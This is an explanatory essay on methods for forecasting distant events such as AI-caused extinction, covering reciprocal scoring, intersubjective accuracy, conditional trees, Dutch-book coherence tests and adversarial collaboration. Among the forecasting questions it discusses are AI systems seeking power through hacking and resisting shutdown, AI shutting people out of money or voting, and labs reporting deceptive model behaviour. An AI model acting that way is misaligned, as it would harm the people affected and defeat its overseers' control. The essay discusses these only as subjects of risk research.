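Shared reading distorts forecasts even when nobody is biased. Suppose every forecaster has read the same article and also has a private piece of evidence that is just as informative. Someone who wanted only to be accurate would give each half the weight. Let *w* be the weight that everyone gives to private evidence. The others' private evidence averages out to the truth, so their average forecast depends on the truth with weight *w*, and half of what a forecaster believes about the truth comes from her own private evidence. With π = 9α, the equilibrium weight satisfies:

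*w* = 0.1 × ½ + 0.9 × ½*w*

This gives *w* = 1/11, or about 9%. Everyone mostly repeats the article because they know everyone else has read it. The two teams would agree closely but ignore most of what their members had found out for themselves.

### Four ways to go wrong

Karger and colleagues concede that the method is not "knave-proof" and discuss four ways it can fail. One is that a forecaster may copy a bias she thinks the other team has. If she suspects that the other team is too optimistic about pandemics, she expects to earn more by being too optimistic herself. They propose recruiting only people with strong records, so that nobody has reason to expect a bias. The 2022 paper adds that forecasters must be unable to guess the other team's starting views. If they can guess them, they may skip the research and answer from a caricature, such as that hawks on China are obsessed with biological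 war.

A forecaster may also ignore something that only she knows. If she has read an important article in a language few people understand, using it will move her away from a team that hasn't read it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each member of a fifty-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a team of twelve, the size they used in their tournament, it is 28%. But anyone who finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

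The other two failures are laziness and cheating. To discourage laziness, organisers can choose people who value their reputations, require regular contributions to team discussions, and have outside judges rate the explanations. Cheating is a new problem because forecasters can't influence an outcome like next week's weather, but two friends on opposite teams can agree on a number and skip the research. To counter this, organisers can keep the teams anonymous, watch how people reason, or use more than two teams. None of these measures would help with an honest disagreement between the teams.

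### A test on questions that resolved

Karger and colleagues tested whether the method makes people more accurate, using questions whose answers would be known within a month. On 4 and 5 June 2021, they asked people recruited through the survey site Prolific to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, vaccinations in India, the oil price, the S&P 500 stock index, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave five percentiles, ranging from the 5th (a value they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below) to the 95th.

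After exclusions, the sample was 1,284 people, randomly assigned to three groups. Everyone received $5. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the $100 prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, five people would each win $100 by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

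The main measure was the squared error of each person's central forecast, so lower scores are better. The researchers standardised it so that zero is the control group's average and one unit is that group's standard deviation. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise its average.

| Group | Error of central forecast (median) | Error over all five percentiles (median) | Minutes spent (median) |
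|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, the reciprocal group was clearly more accurate than the control group and almost level with the Brier group. The gap between the reciprocal and Brier groups was slightly larger in average errors, which were −0.12 for reciprocal scoring and −0.18 for Brier scoring. On the secondary measure, which covers all five percentiles, the reciprocal group did significantly worse than the Brier group (*p* = 0.03) but still better than the control group.

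The secondary result may be weak evidence about knowledge, because the measure rewards narrow ranges. It adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome. Someone who expects 75 degrees but thinks 60 or 90 quite possible would get a better expected score by entering 75 for all five percentiles than by giving an honest range. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, which could account for some or all of its advantage.

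Paying only the top five can tempt people in both scored groups to gamble on an unusual answer to stand out. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) proposes contest rules designed to keep truthful forecasting the best strategy.

A more important limitation is that participants in the reciprocal group predicted a panel of superforecasters rather than one another. They read in the instructions that the panel was known to be very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* points out that this is closer to *proxy scoring*, which scores a forecast against a good substitute for the outcome. The experiment shows that people work harder and forecast better when they expect someone to compare their answers with those of skilled forecasters, but not that two teams paid to match each other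 will settle on the truth. All ten questions also had answers within a month, and each came with a link to past data.

### Two teams and thirteen COVID-19 policies

The second study did use two teams predicting each other. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks, the teams forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how many would die under each of eleven policies and two policy combinations. They were to assume that each policy took effect immediately, so that their answers wouldn't depend on the conditions that usually lead governments to adopt it. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance between her forecasts and the other team's medians.

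The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in much the same order. The rank correlation between their median estimates of lives saved was 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Agreement was weaker on the more optimistic and pessimistic scenarios for 2020, at 0.60 for the 25th percentile and 0.74 for the 75th.

Forecasters across both teams expected the most from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which the median forecaster thought would prevent 48,000 deaths in 2020. The median estimates for the three measures separately add up to about 65,000, so the forecasters seem to have expected their effects to overlap. Other estimates depend on the method of calculation. The median forecaster expected a $20 billion vaccine prize to save no lives in 2020, but subtracting the median forecast of deaths with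 the prize from the median forecast without it gives 15,000 lives saved.

Nobody can check the policy estimates directly, but the forecasts of total deaths resolved. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, or 285,000 according to the paper's appendix. The actual number was about 379,000, which fell between the forecasters' 75th percentile of 333,000 and their 95th of 450,000. Their forecast for 2021 was much worse. The median was about 110,000 and the 95th percentile was 300,000, but by 29 September the United States had already reported 317,000 deaths for the year.

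Teams can rank policies correctly and still misjudge the size of an epidemic, so these errors don't prove the ranking wrong. But the part of their forecasts that could be checked was far too low, so agreement between the teams can't be taken as a sign of accuracy. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research and found mixed support. A study of European regions supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings did relatively little. Several studies found weak support for the forecasters' favourite single policy, the stay-at-home order, perhaps because real orders were looser than the one they had imagined.

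The two teams could have agreed because they read the same sources. Both drew on published models, research papers and news reports. Astral Codex Ten notes that a forecaster could simply find the best-known paper on COVID-19 measures and repeat its results.

Afterwards, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve (63%) said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The participants were experienced forecasters with no obvious ideological quarrel, but the other seven said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven participants said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four had thought the other team might be biased, and three had thought they knew something the other team didn't.

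### When the teams deeply disagree

A harder case is the Forecasting Research Institute's later project on AI risk, in which participants forecast whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, by 2100. The sceptics finished at 0.12% and the worried participants at 20%. A sceptic who has to predict the worried team's median, and knows it is 20%, earns the most by saying 20%. Her answer shows that she knows what the other side thinks, but a reader who took it for her own forecast would badly misunderstand her.

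If both teams play for the prize, they can appear to reach agreement. Suppose everyone knows both camps' real beliefs, and the prize again matters nine times as much as the truth. In equilibrium, each team's forecast is one-tenth its own belief and nine-tenths the other team's forecast:

sceptics = 0.1 × 0.12% + 0.9 × worried team's forecast

worried team = 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × sceptics' forecast

The solution is about 9.5% for the sceptics and 10.6% for the worried team. Their forecasts used to differ by a factor of 167 and now differ by a factor of 1.1, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. The new forecasts lie on either side of 10.06%, the arithmetic mean of the two beliefs, because the penalty is a squared distance in percentage points. If the organisers measured distance in log odds instead, both teams would end up near 1.70%, which corresponds to the geometric mean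 of the odds. The organisers' choice of formula would therefore determine the result, as the choice of pooling rule did.

The opposite problem arises if both teams come from the same camp. Two teams of sceptics can each say 0.12% and collect the full prize, and two teams of worried people can do the same with 20%. Everyone reports honestly in both cases, yet at least one pair of teams must be badly wrong. Assigning people to teams at random, as Karger and colleagues recommend, would put people from both camps on each team. But the teams could then earn the full prize with any number that everyone expects everyone else to choose.

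Organisers can avoid these distortions by asking each person separately for her own forecast and for her prediction of what others will say. Karger and colleagues mention a similar proposal by Peter Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought about China and suggested that the best forecasters would be those who could predict each school's forecasts. That tests whether someone understands the other schools, but gives her no direct reason to be accurate about China.

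### Predicting others in the XPT

On questions about dates after 2030, the XPT rewarded forecasters only for their predictions of other people's forecasts. *Intersubjective accuracy* is how close those predictions came to the actual forecasts.

The people who were best at predicting others gave lower risks. The differences in the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 were very large, according to figures in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Among superforecasters, the most accurate fifth gave 0.4% and the least accurate fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the medians for AI:

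| Risk from AI by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best fifth at predicting others (16 people) | All AI experts | Best fifth at predicting others (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The best-predicting experts were closer to the typical superforecaster than to the typical expert, but there were only five of them. In their peer-reviewed account of the XPT, Karger and colleagues also report that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Their long-range forecasts were especially extreme, unlike their short-range ones. This fits Karger and colleagues' suggestion that participants were looking for confirmation, especially when the risk of an embarrassing result was remote.

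*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests that the people who best predicted others plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. If so, their low forecasts would deserve more trust, because they had considered the case for high risk and rejected it. But Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts, and that superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts, so they may have predicted each other well because they knew each other.

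The *false consensus effect*, people's tendency to overestimate how much others think like them, could also produce the pattern whether or not the low forecasts are right. Suppose everyone guesses that the superforecasters' median for AI extinction lies halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between their own forecast and the actual median of 0.38%. Someone who believes 20% will guess 2.8%, and someone who believes 0.007% will guess 0.05%. Both guesses are off by a factor of about seven, but the first is 2.4 percentage points too high and the second is only 0.33 points too low, so a squared penalty would be about fifty times larger for the first person. Most participants gave low probabilities, so under such a penalty anyone who gave a high one would tend to score badly, even if it was correct.

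The finding is still informative, because how worried other people are is a matter of fact and participants had months of discussion to find out. Those who got it wrong may have paid less attention to their teammates' arguments. But if the scoring hardly penalised guesses that were too low, sceptics could have been just as inattentive without scoring much worse.

The evidence for intersubjective accuracy is better on ordinary questions. The usual way to find good forecasters is to start with thousands of people and score them on many questions (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). This is slow because the questions have to resolve. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* tests a faster method, which rates people by how similar their forecasts are to their peers', and finds that it can identify talented forecasters before any questions have resolved. According to Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency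 test*, methods of this kind rate forecasters almost as well as scoring them against real outcomes does.

Reciprocal scoring works because the median of a crowd is usually accurate on ordinary short-run questions, so a person who can predict the crowd's answer is also close to the truth. Nobody knows whether that holds for questions about extinction by 2100. In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues proposed testing how far into the future it holds by having forecasters answer each long-range question and also predict the other team's forecast, then comparing the two as outcomes become known. They expected predictions of other people's forecasts to stay useful at longer range than direct forecasts, since forecasters get feedback on them within days. Their curves illustrating this were projections, and they warned that teams might agree because of a shared misconception.

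### Rival methods

In *Better scoring rules*, Sempere (2022) objects that reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting which opinion will be mainstream among forecasters. He proposes two replacements, Amplified Oracle and Amplify a Bayesian, and calls the second more speculative.

Another option is to link the forecasts in a chain that ends in a real outcome. Astral Codex Ten uses the example of whether the American economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Traders in 2095 would bet on the outcome itself, traders in 2090 would bet on the 2095 market's price, and so on back to the present. Everyone would get paid within five years, and each price would be tied to the real outcome through the later prices. To make small differences worth betting on, traders could bet on which range the next price will fall in.

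*Recursive forecasting*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes something similar for training AI systems to forecast. The system would predict its own later predictions, and the last of these would be scored against what happened. Redwood Research considers that final comparison essential, because without it the system could predict anything as long as its predictions agreed with one another. Two human teams that earn money only by matching each other could also predict anything as long as they agreed.

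However, a chain of markets would fail on extinction, as a Brier score would, because nobody would be left to collect the payout. Traders in 2095 would therefore price extinction at zero, traders in 2090 would foresee this and do the same, and so on back to today's market. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem by paying people before the outcome, but that also means it never compares their forecasts with reality. To pay people promptly and still score them against real outcomes, organisers have to ask about nearer events that bear on extinction and that people will still be around to record.

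## Conditional trees, which look for nearer questions that bear on the distant one

A forecaster who gives extinction from AI a 10% chance usually has some idea of what would change her mind. Perhaps a deadly accident caused by AI before 2030 would double her forecast. Whether that accident happens is then a *crux*, a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's forecast of the distant event. A *conditional tree* links several cruxes, each with a date and a probability, and gives the forecaster's probability for the distant event after each combination of answers.

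*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interviews with experts produce better cruxes than the questions already on forecasting websites. The distant question was whether AI would cause the world's population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

### From an interview to a tree

The team interviewed 21 experts, most of them in AI safety or governance, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability for the distant event. She then suggested events that she thought were at least 10% likely by an early date, usually 2030, and that would make her much more worried. She chose the best one and said what her forecast would be if it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

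Most of these ideas were too vague to resolve, so a team of question writers made them precise. One expert imagined that AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of some important part of life, as a blacklist does, and that the response would be feeble. The final question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country have done at least one of five things, such as freezing the assets of 1% of the population for a year or keeping 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens out of a national election. It leaves out the feeble response, which was part of what worried the expert.

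The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters who thought extinction from AI very unlikely spent about a minute on each, and the team used their answers to narrow the list. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven experts, nearly all of whom gave extinction at least a 5% chance, each rated a few of them.

### Value of information

Write *U* for the distant event and *c* for the crux. A forecaster gives her probabilities for *U*, for *c*, and for *U* if *c* happens. Her probability for *U* if *c* does not happen then follows:

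P(*U* | not *c*) = [P(*U*) − P(*c*) × P(*U* | *c*)] / P(not *c*)

Suppose a forecaster gives the distant event a 10% chance and the crux 30%, and would raise her forecast for the distant event to 20% if the crux happened. If the crux doesn't happen, her forecast falls to (0.10 − 0.3 × 0.20) / 0.7 = 5.7%.

*Value of information* is how much she expects the answer to change her forecast. McCaslin and colleagues measure a change from *p* to *q* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are:

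KL(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)]

This is the improvement in logarithmic score that someone who believes *q* expects from reporting *q* instead of *p*. The value of information is its average over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(*c*) × KL(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × KL(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*))

In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.0444 + 0.7 × 0.0119 = 0.0216. Learning whether *U* itself will happen would give the maximum, 0.325. The crux therefore gives 6.7% of the maximum, and McCaslin and colleagues report this percentage as the score. A simpler measure, the average squared change in her forecast, gives a similar answer. It is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.043² = 0.0043, which is 4.8% of the 0.09 that full knowledge would give. By either measure, the crux would leave most of her uncertainty in place, even though it could double her forecast.

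The average uses the forecaster's own probability for the crux, so value of information measures what she expects to learn, which may be far from what she would actually learn from the answer. If she wrongly thinks a crux is almost impossible, it will usually get a low score.

She can't expect the answer to raise or lower her forecast on average. In the example, 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7% comes to 10%, which is her current forecast. If she expected the answer to make her more worried on average, she would already have reason to raise her forecast. This also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million can see at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises that forecast to 0.1%.

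### Value of discrimination

A crux that matters to two people won't necessarily bring them closer together. *Value of discrimination* is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between them. For forecasters who give *U* the probabilities *a* and *b*, the disagreement is:

*D* = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

The measure includes both directions because nobody knows which forecaster is right. McCaslin and colleagues calculate *D* now and again for each answer to the crux. They average the two later figures using a compromise probability for the crux, the geometric mean of the two people's odds:

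VOD = *D* now − expected *D* after the answer

A negative result means that the two should expect to disagree more after they learn the answer.

Under this definition, a crux can have a positive value of discrimination only if the two people disagree about how likely it is. If they give it the same probability, neither forecast moves on average, so the gap in percentage points doesn't shrink on average. The gap widens after one answer and narrows after the other, and *D* gives wide gaps more than proportionate weight. Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction at 20% and another at 0.12%, both think a crux is 30% likely, and both would double their forecasts if it happened. Their expected disagreement rises by about 2%, although both consider the crux informative.

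A single crux could close a gap that large only under extreme conditions. Suppose the two agree that extinction has a 40% chance if the crux happens and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. The worried person, who forecasts 20%, must then think the crux is about 50% likely, while the sceptic, who forecasts 0.12%, must give it a chance of about 1 in 2,000.

The study found nothing like this. The experts' average forecast for extinction was 16.8% and the superforecasters' was 0.25%, a 67-fold difference. Their average forecasts for the nearer events were much closer, differing by a factor of at most about 2.3 on every crux that both groups rated.

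### The most informative questions

These four questions had the highest average scores among the superforecasters:

| Crux | Deadline | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, unintended by any human, and the world's response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | 2050 | 6% | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
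| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI system that cost over $5 million after it seeks power, for example by hacking or taking over a bank account | 2050 | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |

The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. The best of these, whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%. The question of whether a language model would beat a top chess grandmaster scored 0.00%. Among questions with deadlines around 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). For later deadlines they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

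The comparison is biased towards the interview questions, because the same superforecasters had helped choose many of them from the original 75. As a check, the team included two questions picked at random from those that had rated poorly in the first round. They scored 0.02% and 0.26%, within the range of the popular questions. Much of the advantage may therefore come from discarding weak questions, which forecasting websites could do without interviewing anyone.

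A question's average score also depends heavily on single answers. One superforecaster gave the question about AI shutting people out a 0.5% chance but would have raised his forecast of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. His score was 25%, and without him the group's average would have been about 0.5% instead of 3.55%. His quick score for the same question two months earlier had been 1.8%. Across all the 2030 questions, the correlation between people's quick scores and their later ones was 0.03. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the questions within either group, so the ranking is a list of candidates for a larger study.

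### What would move each group

The two groups seemed to look for different signs of danger. The superforecasters' highest-scoring questions were about concrete harm. The experts' top question was whether there would still be no *aligned AGI* by 2070. Aligned AGI here means a highly capable AI system that specialists believe reliably has the goals its developers intended. The question scored 14.7% with the experts and 0.37% with the superforecasters. On average, the experts would become more worried if no such system existed by then, and the superforecasters slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

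The experts also expected to learn much less from questions about 2030, which had an average score of 0.63%, than from questions about 2050 to 2070, which averaged 5.9%. The superforecasters' averages were 1.2% and 1.5%. If the experts are right, most of their worry will remain after the 2030 results are known. With four to six experts per question, this is weak evidence about experts in general. The groups also differed in profession, forecasting experience and level of concern, so the study can't show which of these explains their choices.

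Even several warning signs together might not bring the groups into agreement. Seven of the superforecasters later considered all sixteen combinations of answers to four cruxes. The cruxes were AI killing a million people, AI shutting people out, the shutdown of a power-seeking system, and experts concluding that an extinction-level pathogen will become feasible and cheap. By then, the seven's average forecast for extinction had risen to 0.94%, because two of them had raised theirs about fourfold. If all four cruxes happened, they would raise it 10.7-fold, to about 10%, which is still below the experts' forecast before any of the cruxes had happened.

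### What has resolved by December 2026

The deadlines for the four top questions are still years away. Some could resolve positively sooner, but the revenue question can't until the 2030 figures are available. Since August 2024, anyone has been able to forecast on all four through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). In January 2025, 16 people forecasting on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* put the chance at 7.9%. The same question was still open on Manifold in December 2025, where a handful of traders put it at 34%.

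A lower-ranked question, about deceptive AI, appears to have met its conditions for resolving positively, although the institute has not announced a resolution. Any of three events by 2030 would be enough, including a top AI lab publicly reporting that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. Leading labs had published such reports about their own models by late 2026. The superforecasters gave the question a 32% chance of resolving positively and expected to become about three times as worried if it did. The experts gave it a 66% chance and expected to become only about 10% more worried.

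McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again as the questions resolve, to see whether they update as they said they would. A failure to update would be hard to interpret here, because the study's short summary of the question describes a costly incident, while a lab's report is enough to resolve it even if no such incident occurs. A superforecaster who had imagined a costly incident could reasonably leave their forecast unchanged after reading about a laboratory test.

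### Overlapping cruxes and inconsistent answers

Forecasters can't simply multiply the effects of several cruxes together, because cruxes often share a cause. Taken one at a time, the four cruxes in the combined survey would multiply the superforecasters' forecasts by averages of 13.4, 23.2, 2.4 and 1.9. The product is about 1,400, which would turn a forecast of 0.25% into an impossible 350%. The superforecasters' own multiplier for all four together was 10.7. Part of the difference comes from individuals with extreme answers. Other warning signs are also more likely in a world where AI has already killed a million people, so each adds less.

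People may also disagree about which cruxes overlap. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, imagines two forecasters, Arjun and Bernice. Arjun thinks in terms of general institutional competence, so he treats two questions about how governments handle different crises as nearly the same question. Bernice thinks that competence in one crisis is weak evidence of competence in another, so she needs both answers. If a researcher gave them the same tree, this difference would not show in their numbers. Molly suggests that they forecast on each other's trees instead and discuss where their answers differ.

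Conditional forecasts are also hard to give consistently. A person might give extinction a 10% chance, a crux 30%, and extinction 40% if the crux happens. Those forecasts imply a 12% chance that both happen, which is more than the chance of extinction alone. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often made this mistake at first. Their survey software flagged such answers and prompted forecasters to revise them.

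Molly prefers to keep inconsistent answers, because thinking about a crux may have changed the forecaster's mind, which would show that the crux is informative. But carelessness can produce the same inconsistency. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance, then says 20% whether or not the crux happens. The two conditional forecasts imply that the crux makes no difference, yet the uncorrected formula scores it at 13.7% of the maximum, twice the score of the consistent example above. Asking the forecaster to revise the original forecast before calculating the score would avoid this.

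The method is also labor-intensive. The experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. Language models may be able to do some of the work. At a small event in 2023, participants rated cruxes without knowing their source, and on average they rated those written by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as more informative than those written by other participants.

### Why a conditional forecast doesn't show what a policy would do

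A forecaster who believes that mask mandates save lives may still expect more COVID-19 deaths in places that introduce one than in places that don't, because governments tend to introduce mandates when an epidemic is getting worse.

For example, suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely. Without a mandate, the severe wave kills 100,000 people and the mild one 20,000, and a mandate reduces deaths by a fifth in either case. Governments introduce mandates in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. The expected numbers of deaths are:

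with a mandate: 0.8 × 80,000 + 0.2 × 16,000 = 67,200

without a mandate: 0.2 × 100,000 + 0.8 × 20,000 = 36,000

Both forecasts are correct, but an official who mistook the difference between them for the policy's effect would conclude that masks cause 31,200 deaths. This is why the reciprocal-scoring study of COVID-19 policies asked forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately, regardless of conditions.

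The same problem affects warning signs about AI. On average, the experts in the 2024 study would become nearly twice as worried if AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study objected that such an event could frighten governments into acting and so reduce the danger. The event could reveal that AI is more dangerous than people thought and still make it safer than it would otherwise have been. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask the experts to separate these two effects, and they say the links in their trees need not be causal.

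An official can therefore use a conditional tree to decide which events to watch for, but not which to bring about or prevent. The forecasts of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress have the same limitation. They show how worried experts would be in a world with rapid progress. Such a world may differ from a slower one in many other ways, so the forecasts don't show how much safer a policy of slowing AI down would make people.

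### Coherence checks

Researchers can also test forecasts without knowing the outcome by checking whether they are consistent with each other. The probability a forecaster gives to extinction by 2050 shouldn't be higher than the probability she gives to extinction by 2100, and her probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. If a set of forecasts breaks such rules, someone could guarantee a profit by betting at those probabilities. Such a set of bets is called a *Dutch book*.

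*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting at a model's probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 AI models about the next day's returns on various stocks. One model gave a small fall a 40% chance, a small rise 38.33%, and a small move in either direction 81.67%. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. A bettor could buy the two separate outcomes for 78.33 cents and sell the combined one for 81.67 cents, keeping 3.3 cents whatever the stock did.

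The least coherent model allowed about 100 times as much guaranteed profit as the most coherent one. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But adding irrelevant information to a prompt could make the answers ten times less coherent.

Making forecasts coherent may improve their accuracy only slightly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) started with a forecasting system built on GPT-5.1 and generated related questions for each question it answered. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent set removed the inconsistencies but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. They then trained a small model to revise the answers together, using the system's reasoning on all the related questions. This removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without access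 to the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from using the reasoning on one question to correct the answer to another.

Training on real outcomes can also make a model's long-term forecasts more consistent. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* when they trained a small language model on questions generated from past news stories.

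A coherence check on extinction forecasts could catch the careless XPT participants who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, but it can't show whether 20% or 0.12% is closer to the truth. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. A worried expert and a sceptical superforecaster can each answer hundreds of related questions without contradicting themselves and still disagree about extinction by a factor of more than a hundred.

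## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree about AI risk

Even when a worried expert and a sceptical superforecaster both hold coherent views, they can try to find out together why they disagree. In an *adversarial collaboration*, people with opposing views agree in advance on how to examine their dispute, then do so together. Scientists usually design an experiment that both sides accept as a fair test, often with a neutral arbiter's help, and publish the result together whichever side it favours.

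The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was the method's best-known advocate. In 2003 he argued that it would bring science closer to its ideal as "a cumulative social product". A recent example, *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025), tested three rival views about who is slowest to change their beliefs when given evidence: conservatives, people at both political extremes, or neither side in particular. Its subtitle, "The Answer Depends on the Question", summarizes the outcome of two studies with 6,181 participants.

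Mixed results like this are typical. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 such projects and asked whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated, for example because each theory had turned out to hold under different conditions. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponent had changed their views too little. Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do another adversarial collaboration, and most thought the work better than their other research.

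Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and everyone who answered came from a project that was finished or nearly finished, so these figures describe collaborations that went well. But many teams dropped out of a blog's contest for adversarial collaborations, according to a comment under the forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*.

Because no experiment can show who is right about AI risk in 2100, the two sides can only look for the reasons they disagree and for earlier events that would change their minds.

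### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

The eleven sceptics had all taken part in the XPT and had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The team expected them to put the chance above 10%, and found them largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

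The central question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The term covered human extinction, or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It did not cover all humans choosing to become digital beings.

For eight weeks, participants argued on an online forum and wrote out the reasons for their forecasts. Every two weeks, each sceptic also had a video call with a worried participant. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The team paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on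 the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics at the start | Sceptics at the end | Worried group at the start | Worried group at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, from a factor of about 330 apart in odds to about 210. But the sceptics' mean moved away from the worried group's, because the sceptics' two highest forecasts came down.

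The individual forecasts show that the change in the medians means little. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% because the person in the middle made exactly that change. This participant did so because people had begun to take AI risk seriously faster than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were paying attention. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited the political response, and only one explicitly credited the project's discussions. That person moved from 65% to 55% after coming to think it more likely that AI would take control without killing everyone.

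Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one left theirs unchanged and one corrected a typing error. Some of their reasons had little to do with AI. One doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. Another realised that there was about a 50% chance of revising the forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and so immediately multiplied it by ten, which still brought it to only about one in ten million.

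### Whether the two sides misunderstood each other

Critics of the XPT had suggested that its superforecasters never properly heard the case for AI risk, because the discussion was thin and few participants could make that case well. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the new study partly to test this. If misunderstanding had caused the gap, weeks of discussion with well-informed opponents should have narrowed it.

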